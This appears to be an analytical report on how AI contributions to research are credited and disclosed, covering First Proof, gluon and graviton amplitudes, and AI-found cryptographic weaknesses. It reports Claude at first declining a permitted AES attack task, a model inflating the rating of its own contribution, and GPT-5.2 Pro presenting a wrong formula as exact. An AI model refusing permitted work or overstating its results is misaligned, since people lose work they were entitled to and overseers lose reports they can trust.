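Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Costs also fell, from $117 for OpenAI's model in June to $36 for GPT-6 Astra's run, and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil. Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

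First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the second round. ProofCouncil's recorded score rose by three, from six to nine, so its increase is two only if its second-round score includes credit for the missing solution to Problem 6. The problems and the scoring had also changed, so neither figure measures progress exactly.

ProofCouncil again did better than the model alone, solving two more problems than GPT-6 Astra at about 52 times the cost. MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. One run is not enough to show that MerLean's harness made the model worse, but a company should not assume that adding a harness will help.

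Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right (60%). GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right (70%). In this small sample, the fact that Siege declined some problems would not have given a mathematician more reason to trust the answers it gave.

Giving credit for earlier work remained a weakness. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

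First Proof has published the prompt for Astra, the code and logs, all the solutions and the referees' reports. Other developers can now try the same problems, but their results will be weaker evidence. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a test of its own system, Ansatz, on the ten third-round problems. A second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, and nobody reviewed the proofs as part of that grading. A system could therefore do well by reaching the right conclusions with faulty proofs.

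### Unreleased models

The main drawback of First Proof's design is that it excludes the models behind many of the most important announcements. In the second round, systems could use only models that the public could access by May 28. Google DeepMind's Aletheia was therefore ineligible, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Nature's coverage. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers also turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models.

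First Proof had a good reason not to score internal models. It exists to inform mathematicians and the public about systems they can use, if they can pay for them. Scoring an internal model would have given its developer publicity for a system that those readers could not try.

For the third round, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) again required an open-source harness that calls publicly available models, with one attempt at each question. For the fourth round, in January 2027, First Proof plans to test open-weight and frontier systems separately, but has not announced any arrangement for unreleased systems.

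The delay can be short. OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra in August, and First Proof tested the public GPT-6 Astra two months later. The public model's seven correct proofs from a single generic prompt make it more believable that Astra could do substantial mathematics alone, although the internal version may differ and proving a lemma of known difficulty is different from solving a famous open problem. The proofs cannot show how much help Astra had with any of the August results.

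Independent tests of unreleased models are possible, since Adamczewski and Bloom included a pre-release version of Astra in FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof's organisers had also written in their first paper that they were open to agreements to test frontier systems on the second set of problems before publishing it. An arrangement that admitted internal models could work like this:

1. The developer fixes one version of the model and gives First Proof private access to it.
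2. First Proof runs the harness on its own computer and keeps the problems secret until the test begins.
3. The developer agrees beforehand that First Proof will publish the prompt, outputs, logs and score, however bad the result. This prevents a silent withdrawal.
4. An independent observer checks who has access to the developer's computers during the run.
5. First Proof lists the result separately from those of public systems, and repeats the test if the developer later releases the same version.

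The fourth step would matter more for an internal model than for a public one, because outsiders can later send the same problems to a public model's service and see whether it performs similarly. With an internal model, they would have to trust that the private service contained only the model, and that no employee was reading the problems or improving the answers.

A developer might not want to publish the outputs of an unreleased model, because competitors could study them or use them to train their own models. First Proof could publish the score and the proofs immediately and withhold the full logs until the model's release. Developers that already publish their internal models' proofs would reveal little more than they do now.

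## Reporting results in physics, biology and medicine

First Proof could test AI systems on rented computers because a proof contains everything a referee needs to check it. A paper reporting that a drug protects eye cells instead describes laboratory measurements, which other scientists have to repeat to be confident of the result. People also usually design or carry out the experiments, so "discovered by AI" could refer to the idea, the drug, the analysis of the data or all of these.

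Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics, since a reader can check a calculation on paper, but only an experiment can show whether the calculation describes nature.

### The stages of a discovery

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) divides research into five stages: reading the literature, forming and planning a hypothesis, experimenting, validating the results and reporting them. Assigning credit requires a finer division, because one person may choose the question and another may choose which candidates to test. The table uses a finer division for an invented project that ends with a company announcing that its AI has discovered a treatment for a kidney disease.

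| Stage | What happened | What the company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A kidney specialist asked for a drug that reduces scarring | Who chose the disease and the aim, and why |
| Background | Staff gave the system 300 papers, 12 of them their own | The papers and data supplied, and any unpublished results that staff already knew |
| Hypothesis | The system proposed 15 mechanisms and the specialist picked one | All the proposals, the system's ranking and who made the choice |
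| Candidates | The system listed 40 existing drugs and a chemist rejected 30 as toxic or unavailable | How many candidates there were, who rejected them and for what reasons |
| Experiment | Technicians tested the other ten on kidney cells | Who designed and carried out the tests, and whether they used cells, animals or patients |
| Analysis | A statistician removed two faulty batches of data, and the system found that one drug worked | The raw data, the code and every exclusion |
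| Independent test | Nobody outside the company has repeated the work | Who repeated it, their ties to the company and what they found |

Failed candidates matter more here than failed attempts do in mathematics, because a drug can pass a test by chance, whereas a proof found on the hundredth attempt is still a proof. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten useless drugs will pass. Readers therefore need to know how many drugs were tested to judge whether the finding is true, as well as how good the system is. A second, independent test of the drug that passed would help a great deal, because a useless drug would have only a 5% chance of passing again.

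Background material can contain as much of the answer as a prompt. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Co-Scientist, Google's research system, as a group of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. In 2025, Co-Scientist proposed a hypothesis about how genes move between bacteria. To judge a hypothesis like this, readers need to know which papers the system received and what the laboratory had already published. If those papers contained most of the explanation, a match with the laboratory's unpublished experiments would still support the hypothesis, but would be weaker evidence of the system's originality.

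Insilico Medicine's lung drug rentosertib has been in a Phase 3 trial since September 2026. Such a trial can show whether a drug helps patients, but not whether AI chose the drug's target protein, designed the molecule or did both.

### Robin's eye drug

Ghareeb and Chang (2025) present Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that combines agents for searching the literature with agents for analysing data. Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. Ghareeb and Chang say nobody had previously proposed it for this disease.

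The Robin paper's abstract calls the system's approach "semi-autonomous", but also calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate in repeated rounds of laboratory work. These descriptions are consistent only if they refer to different stages. Robin generated the hypotheses, proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but people carried out the experiments, so "validate" is a generous word for Robin's part.

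The abstract also describes ripasudil both as a "novel treatment" and as a "promising therapeutic candidate". The second description is safer, because the abstract mentions no tests on patients. It also omits the number of drugs that failed. Many people read only the abstract, and "one of ten drugs tested" would add just five words.

Adam, a robot that King helped to create in the 2000s, studied the genes of yeast. It chose experiments that could distinguish between competing hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. "Autonomous" includes the experiments when applied to Adam, but not when applied to Robin.

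### The gluon formula

The division of work behind a February 2026 result about gluons is unusually clear, although readers have to piece it together from several sources. Gluons are the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on how its spin lines up with its motion. According to a standard textbook argument, if exactly one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero at the simplest level of approximation.

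*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment doesn't occur in ordinary spacetime, but it can in a mathematical version with two time and two space dimensions. Physicists therefore have to check the result by calculation, much as they would a theorem.

The paper's main formula covers a special region of these momenta. Apart from some standard factors, it gives the amplitude for n gluons as a product of n − 2 terms. Each term is half the sum of two signs, so it equals 1 if both are plus, −1 if both are minus and 0 if they differ. The product is therefore always 1, −1 or 0. For six gluons, the formula replaces an expression of 32 terms with a product of four.

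Guevara and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula, that a new internal OpenAI model proved it and that the solution was "checked by hand". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) and Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) add details about the earlier steps, as does *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* by Krys, a physicist who studied such amplitudes for four years as a doctoral student.

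| Step | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem | Andrew Strominger, a Harvard physicist and one of the authors | Harvard Gazette |
| Found the gap in the textbook argument | Almost certainly people | Krys |
| Calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons | People, by hand | OpenAI |
| Identified the special region | People, with help from GPT-5.2 Pro | Krys |
| Simplified the expressions | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI |
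| Guessed the general formula | GPT-5.2 Pro | Guevara and colleagues |
| Proved it | The internal model, in about 12 hours | Guevara and colleagues; OpenAI for the time |
| Checked it | People, who spent a week on checking and writing | Guevara and colleagues; Harvard Gazette for the time |

The paper credits AI only with the guess and the proof. It describes the simplification with the words "we find", so someone who read only the paper would probably credit people with a step that OpenAI attributes to the model.

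OpenAI's headline has the opposite problem. The finding in the paper's title, that these amplitudes are not zero, came from people. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) states that physicists had already conjectured that the amplitudes could be non-zero for restricted momenta, and that the gluon paper confirmed this. GPT-5.2's new result was the formula. That is still impressive, since Krys estimates that a physicist with the same training would have less than a 5% chance of finding the proof without strong help.

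Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that he and his colleagues had tried the problem on ChatGPT in spring 2025, when "it just fumbled". Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement mentions this failure. Mentioning it would have made the later success more informative, because the failure suggests how much the models had improved in less than a year. Strominger also chose a problem that people understood well enough to state clearly, which made it a good test but not a typical physics problem.

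OpenAI published no prompts for the gluon work, so it is unclear whether the internal model was given the conjectured formula or only the question. OpenAI's announcement describes the model as "coming up with the same formula" and then proving it. In a roundup, Anthropic (2026) restated this as the model having "independently derived" the formula. That may be right, but the task would have been easier if the model had been given the formula. OpenAI also calls the proof "formal", although the paper sketches an ordinary written argument and mentions no proof assistant.

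Krys tested whether a model could have found the gap in the textbook argument. Krys gave Claude Opus 4.6 three prompts with web search off, each three or four times. The first asked whether the argument had exceptions, the second added that it had a flaw, and the third added that it failed for particular momenta and asked in what kind of spacetime this happened. The model found the gap only with a hint. This was a small test on a different model, but it supports crediting people with that step.

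### The graviton transcript

Three weeks later the same five authors extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in only one sentence, which says that GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal model "played a significant role at all stages of this project". This wording could describe anything from checking algebra to finding the whole result.

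This time, OpenAI (2026) also published a 110-page transcript. The physicists pasted in the gluon paper and asked GPT-5.2 Pro to generalise it to gravity. They supplied the equation that builds large gravity amplitudes from smaller ones and listed the properties that a correct answer should have. The model worked for about 19 minutes before its first attempt, and for 26 to 36 minutes before each of the next four.

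OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) credits the model with introducing the paper's main mathematical tool, the matrix-tree theorem, and the published transcript supports this. The theorem uses a single calculation to replace a sum over every way of linking a set of points without loops. The model named the theorem in its first attempt, before a physicist told it to use it.

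It also contains a mistake that OpenAI's announcement omits. The model's first formula was wrong even for three gravitons. In that case the formula depends on three quantities that must have the same size, and if that size is 2, the first formula gives 12 while the published one gives 2. The model at first called its formula only a target, but in the next answer presented it as the precise result. It reached the right value after the physicists asked it to work out the general case and to verify one step explicitly. None of these requests pointed out the mistake, so the model deserves credit for the correction, though they may have led it to the calculation that exposed the problem.

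Krys lists the physicists' prompts and finds "basically no strong steering". The list omits one of the more substantial instructions, a request to verify a step. It includes a request to look for conditions that would simplify the answer, "for instance a particular ordering" of certain variables. Krys credits the AI with finding the special region in the final paper, but that region is defined by such an ordering, and the model found the right one after a person had suggested that kind of condition. The model and the person both deserve some credit, and readers can see this only because OpenAI published the exact wording of the prompts.

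The transcript is still incomplete. About halfway through, a notice marks the conversation as a branch of another chat, whose name begins with "Branch". ChatGPT users can branch a conversation to continue it in more than one way, so the physicists may have tried other continuations and published the most successful. OpenAI calls the transcript the "initial exchange" and mentions later work with GPT-5.2 Pro on a symmetry of the amplitudes. The transcript shows neither that work nor the internal model's contribution. A list of all the sessions would provide much of the missing information.

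The authors checked both results themselves, and two of the five work for OpenAI. This is less of a problem than it would be in biology, because other physicists can redo the calculations without a laboratory, though they can't check how the work was divided.

### Statements by other researchers

*Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026) shows that a short statement can explain how AI contributed to a result, even without a transcript. The conjecture sets a minimum for the total mass of a space containing black holes, based on the area of their horizons, and the paper proves it for a particular class of cases. According to the paper, the researchers derived a central identity without AI in early February. From mid-February, they used Claude to do the algebra behind a more general version and to check every identity.

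Claude also made some useful mathematical suggestions. The paper says that a person who made similar ones would have been invited to be a co-author, but it calls the help "not decisive". Both can be true, since many co-authors contribute something useful that the others could have managed without. The paper could be rated H or C on Google DeepMind's autonomy scale, and its explanation of Claude's help is more informative than either letter.

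They also report abandoning a route they had explored with Claude that might have led to a full proof of the conjecture. The arguments became so complicated that they lost confidence in them. They say Claude would have been the lead author if the arguments had been right. Few accounts of successful projects include a failure like this, though describing it took only a few sentences.

Models do not reliably judge their own contributions. For *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026), a physicist kept a timestamped transcript and rated the AI's contributions on a numbered scale. The AI rated one of its own contributions at level 8, although it was level 4 by the scale's definitions. The physicist did not object during the conversation but corrected the rating in the paper. An author who asks a model to draft the statement on AI use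 should check the draft against the transcript.

Individual researchers can publish the whole record. One physicist put the complete, unedited transcripts for a physics paper and for their essay *Co-Authoring with AI* (2026) in a public repository. A company may have commercial reasons to withhold an internal model's output, but these apply much less to the messages its staff typed to it.

### Journal rules and the mathematicians' proposals

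The *Science* journals' 2023 rule on AI tools requires more disclosure of prompts than the Leiden Declaration does. OpenAI said it was submitting the gluon paper for publication. Under a rule like this, the authors would have to publish the messages that led to the formula and identify the internal model. They would not have to mention the failed attempt in 2025 or say how many times they ran either model.

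AGMAI and Jiang and colleagues ask for failures to be reported. Experimental scientists have even more reason to report them, because unreported failures can make a false result look true. But mathematicians wrote these proposals for work done on paper or on a computer, and the proposals don't cover who prepared the samples, who decided to exclude a measurement or whether another laboratory repeated the experiment. A biology paper could therefore satisfy every item on the merged checklist and still omit the steps its conclusion depends on.

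The distinction between whether a result is correct and where it came from also applies in these fields. Tian and Narayanan argue that a lemma supplied by AI remains an AI-assisted contribution after people have checked it. Likewise, if Robin suggested ripasudil and people showed that it worked on cells, a fair report would credit Robin with the suggestion and the people with the experiment.

King wants AI scientists to keep complete provenance, a record of where every result came from. In a laboratory, that record has to include people's decisions, such as throwing away a cloudy sample or repeating a test that gave an unexpected result, because these decisions can determine whether a drug appears to work.

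## Why reports stay incomplete

Developers' announcements fall well short of the complete provenance King wants. Companies have commercial and practical reasons for leaving things out, and in December 2026 two of them also cited public safety. Each reason justifies withholding some of the record, but usually less than developers have withheld.

### Commercial and practical reasons

A detailed description of an unreleased model could reveal how the developer built it or when it will come out. Developers can distinguish one internal model from another without such a description, but their reports often don't. In the first round of First Proof, for example, OpenAI referred to "an internal model" when its staff had prompted a series of versions. A company could give each version a fixed label and later say which public model it became. Readers would then know whether two results came from the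 same system, and competitors would learn almost nothing.

Raw reasoning is more sensitive because competitors can train their models on it. A model can learn from a long, successful chain of thought how to break down a hard problem, as well as the answer. This is a good reason to publish a summary instead, and a company that has spent months refining a prompt may want to protect the prompt too. But competitors would gain very little from employees' own messages, such as "Lemma 2 fails when n = 4", so this concern doesn't justify withholding them. The company could also let an independent mathematician compare its summary with the raw text under a confidentiality agreement.

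A company that waits to publish a result may lose priority. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that scooping, or beating someone to a result after hearing about their work, is more common among mathematicians than they like to admit. Even a day can matter, since Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler proof only about 12 hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Haste can excuse a missing literature search, which takes time, but the company has the prompt when the run starts, so haste doesn't excuse leaving it out. A company in a hurry could post the proof to establish its date and promise the rest of the report within two weeks.

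Checking the logs for passwords, personal details and other people's unpublished work is a bigger obstacle to releasing them than their size. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. If each had written a million tokens, at roughly four characters per token, the text would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Employees' own messages are a tiny part of such a log, so the company could check and publish those first.

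Outside collaborators may also have shared ideas or frank opinions in confidence. A company shouldn't publish an expert's private email just because an employee pasted it into a prompt, but deleting the whole entry would lead readers to think the model had no mathematical help. The company can instead replace the email with a note such as "2:20 p.m. Outside expert suggested a lemma; wording withheld at their request."

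### The cryptographic weaknesses

The strongest case for secrecy so far comes from a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on December 5. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they were not publishing their "methods or exact discovery timelines". They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

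Unlike a proof in graph theory, an attack on encryption can do harm if outsiders reproduce and improve it. They may eventually be able to read private messages or forge signatures, and replacing the vulnerable systems can take years. Even an algorithm's name could help an attacker, just as people knew which answer to look for once they heard that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Anthropic took less of a risk when it published its July attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, since *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that the work affected no production systems.

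Two governments have confirmed part of the companies' account. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency.

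Outsiders therefore have good evidence that a real discovery was made, but almost none about how. The phrase "while testing unreleased models" could describe a model finding an attack from a one-line prompt or a cryptographer working with a model for months. Without the timelines, outsiders also can't check that the two companies made their discoveries separately.

Secrecy caused problems of its own. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes how people who lacked information speculated about increasingly dire outcomes, including fears that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged.

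People also began to guess the algorithm. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). He inferred that the discovery might be a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used to encrypt web traffic. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do. The companies and the NSA have not confirmed this. If the guess is right, withholding the algorithm's name gave less protection than it seemed to, because attackers could read the same guidance.

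### What developers can still disclose, and to whom

Anthropic had handled an earlier set of results on lattices differently. Lattices are the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards, and the companies say the unpublished weaknesses are unrelated to them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reports that Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on November 16. The group has 21 members and advises on how to disclose attacks. Anthropic published the results on November 30, and the group announced the same day that the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier ones.

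Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises this process and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Rumours spread anyway, and Knodel notes that news of the group's existence fed them. When Anthropic published, independent experts were ready to explain what the results meant, but academic cryptographers have largely been silent about the December weaknesses. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

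The table suggests how a developer could divide the record of a dangerous result.

| Information | Who could have it now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A label for the model version | Everyone | It contains nothing about the attack |
| Who did what, in general terms | Everyone | "The model proposed the main idea after three weeks of expert guidance" gives away no mathematics |
| Time and cost | Government and briefed cryptographers | A low figure would tell attackers that the weakness is easy to find |
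| Affected algorithms | Also the organisations that must replace them | They cannot plan repairs without the name |
| Systems that resisted attack | Government and briefed cryptographers | A full public list would expose the weak systems by elimination |
| Prompts, method and transcript | A few cryptographers, in confidence | They could check the result and its origin |

The fifth row involves a conflict between full reporting and security. CIRG urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Reports of failed attacks are especially valuable in cryptography, because they give people reason to trust a system. Anthropic could safely report in November that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, but a similar report on today's encryption might have to wait.

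Secrecy should also be temporary. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google, describes the usual convention in computer security of withholding details while people repair the vulnerable systems, then publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing the rest, although they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They may not be free to choose a date, since Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules that would give the agency a "first look" at future findings.

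Google's paper also shows that a company can prove it has a result without revealing it. In March 2026, Google researchers announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a form of elliptic-curve encryption. They withheld the design but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the evidence. Their program took the secret design as input, tested it on 9,000 random cases and certified its size.

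Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan soon found a flaw that let them "prove" false claims, including that they had an attack that used none of the required logical operations. Google fixed the flaw in April, but its method had stayed secret for only a few days. Even a flawless proof of this kind would show only that a company has an attack, not whether a model or a person found it.

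### How often authors disclose their use of AI

Most researchers who use AI have no national secrets to protect, but many of them don't report using it either. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a professor at Ghent University, counted the statements about AI use in new papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post work before publication. De Bie opened all 152 papers that appeared in two categories from September 14 to 18.

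| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 5.3% |
| AI used for mathematics | 28 | 25 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last row probably underestimates actual use. If all the statements are accurate, the true share is between 35%, if none of the silent authors used AI for mathematics, and 91%, if all of them did.

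De Bie then emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement or, where one existed, to thank them and sometimes suggest improvements. De Bie had received 33 replies by the time of writing up the results, about one for every five papers. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, but some refused to name the model they had used. De Bie does not say how many statements authors added, so the effect of asking remains unclear.

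*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, August 2026) compared the AI disclosures computer scientists want to read with those they write. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 researchers to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 4.02 for creating synthetic data and 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, but below 2.5 for editing for readability. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision. While 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the work and 62% expected an account of human oversight, fewer than half wanted the model's name.

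Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to find and classify 13,867 statements in papers from two conferences. Such statements appeared in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. Most covered a use that the survey's respondents thought rarely needs disclosure. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the text, and authors took responsibility for the work in only 23%. The same three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It may have been true of some of those papers, but their authors can hardly have written it to describe each project.

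Both studies concern individual authors, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often companies leave things out. An author who got a lemma from ChatGPT may want to play down the model's part, while a company advertising its model may want to play down its staff's part. A form with only the question "Did you use AI?" would catch the author's omission but miss the company's. Readers' modest interest in the model's name doesn't carry over to developers' announcements either, because those announcements are about the model.

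The studies suggest that a rule for developers should specify which details to report. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none of the four main computing societies specifies what details a statement must contain, and the Leiden Declaration also leaves this open. Without such requirements, it is easy to give vague answers. Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey also supports asking for more detail when a developer claims that its model worked nearly alone. De Bie adds that outside mathematicians who work with companies should always disclose funding or early access to models.

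### Whether to make disclosure compulsory

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and at least 12 of the 42 assigned to Kretschmer were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. One of them received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether an AI-generated paper could get past referees, and planned to use the reviews to train their system.

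SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer calls its policy vague and "effectively useless". Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who disclosed gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer concludes that the rules need to be more demanding. But the same experience supports the main objection to such rules, which is that honest authors do worse than dishonest ones if reviewers mark down papers for their AI statements and nobody checks the papers without them.

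The evidence for such a penalty is mixed. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which people judged research abstracts with different stated levels of human and AI involvement. Abstracts written by people and edited by AI scored highest for clarity, while those written entirely by AI scored lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about where it came from, and adding one increased trust. Disclosure therefore seems to help authors who used AI lightly and may hurt those who relied on it heavily. However, the experiment tested abstracts, and readers who can check a proof may care less about who wrote it.

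Disclosure can have other drawbacks. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who reports using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, which could prejudice a reviewer. They suggest hiding such statements during review. But disclosure can also give an author some defence if detection software wrongly indicates that they used AI more than they reported. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, which suggests that some people don't disclose their use of AI because they consider it appropriate or normal, not because they fear a penalty.

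Nobody seems to have measured whether developers are penalized for disclosing more, but they could be. After the 2025 Olympiad, for example, a reader who assumed that OpenAI's model had no hints because OpenAI didn't mention any would have rated Google DeepMind lower for disclosing that its model had some.

This argument supports a common rule more than it supports voluntary disclosure. If every developer had to answer the same questions, and could answer "withheld" but not leave a blank, readers would no longer mistake an omission for having nothing to disclose. Somebody would still have to check the answers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns training data, describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and any means of ensuring that it is accurate. For mathematical results, an independent reviewer could pick a few announcements at random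 each year and compare each company's answers with its logs.

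## Checking three announcements against the checklist

A reviewer comparing a company's answers with its logs would start with what the company had already published. The three results below came from Anthropic or its staff: the July attack on the HAWK signature scheme, the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the December answer to the invariant subspace problem. All three are correct, but the public record of how people and Claude reached them is uneven.

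### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK, a signature scheme whose designers include researchers at Leiden University, is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. By July it had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice problem being hard to solve. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. Earlier research had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected running time at about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would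 need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended.

Anthropic disclosed more about this result than about the other two. Its announcement, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, names the model as Claude Mythos Preview, which Cryptography Engineering (2026) described the next day as still unreleased. Several agents worked together in a sealed-off computing environment with Python, the mathematics software Sage and published papers on cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

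Anthropic also discloses that the operator, the researcher who ran Claude, came from theoretical computer science and did not specialise in lattices. This detail is especially useful because such a person is unlikely to have thought of the symmetry and passed it to the model. According to Anthropic, the operator gave only project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The key idea came from two agents, one that dismissed it too early as infeasible and another that found a way to make it work.

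Anthropic's post describes Claude's independence in three different ways. One passage has Claude working "mostly autonomously", another "semi-autonomously", and in a third a researcher "worked together with Claude". *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, where the method's designers work, more modestly describes Claude as helping to discover the attack. All of these descriptions could fit the same 60 hours. The operator's messages would show which fits best, but the post doesn't include them.

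It does include messages for a second attack, on a version of the AES cipher weakened to seven of its ten rounds. Claude at first would not look for a new attack, saying experts had studied the cipher too thoroughly. An employee replied that models "need a good amount of prompting", and Claude rewrote its own harness to search for more original ideas. The employee later asked Claude why it shouldn't attack seven rounds. Over the next three days the employee sent three more substantive messages, telling Claude to look for new attacks, keep the same target and ignore easy findings.

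Anthropic printed these messages with their spelling mistakes, though it abridged one, and released the chain of thought in which the main idea appeared. The quoted messages contain no cryptographic technique. But a person chose the target and kept Claude working on it, so "fully autonomously", which Anthropic says elsewhere in the post, is too strong. Readers can see this from the published material, but they cannot do so for HAWK.

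The HAWK disclosures support the sentence "According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry behind the attack in about 60 hours of work, with organisational help from a researcher who was not a lattice expert," but not "Claude broke HAWK by itself for $100,000." The $100,000 excludes the researcher's time, and the post doesn't report how many other schemes or runs were tried without success.

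### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the primes up to a given number can never grow much faster than that number's square root, which allows an error of about 550 at a million. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a formula called the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine the errors in the estimate. Alpöge's code also proves a generalisation to a family of related functions.

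The checking is very well documented. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's agent helped check a proof that Anthropic's model had helped find. This hardly matters, because the programs that accept or reject the proof are separate from Claude, and the Lean community reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two of these programs also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

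Much less is public about the months before the release. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and no paper. Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

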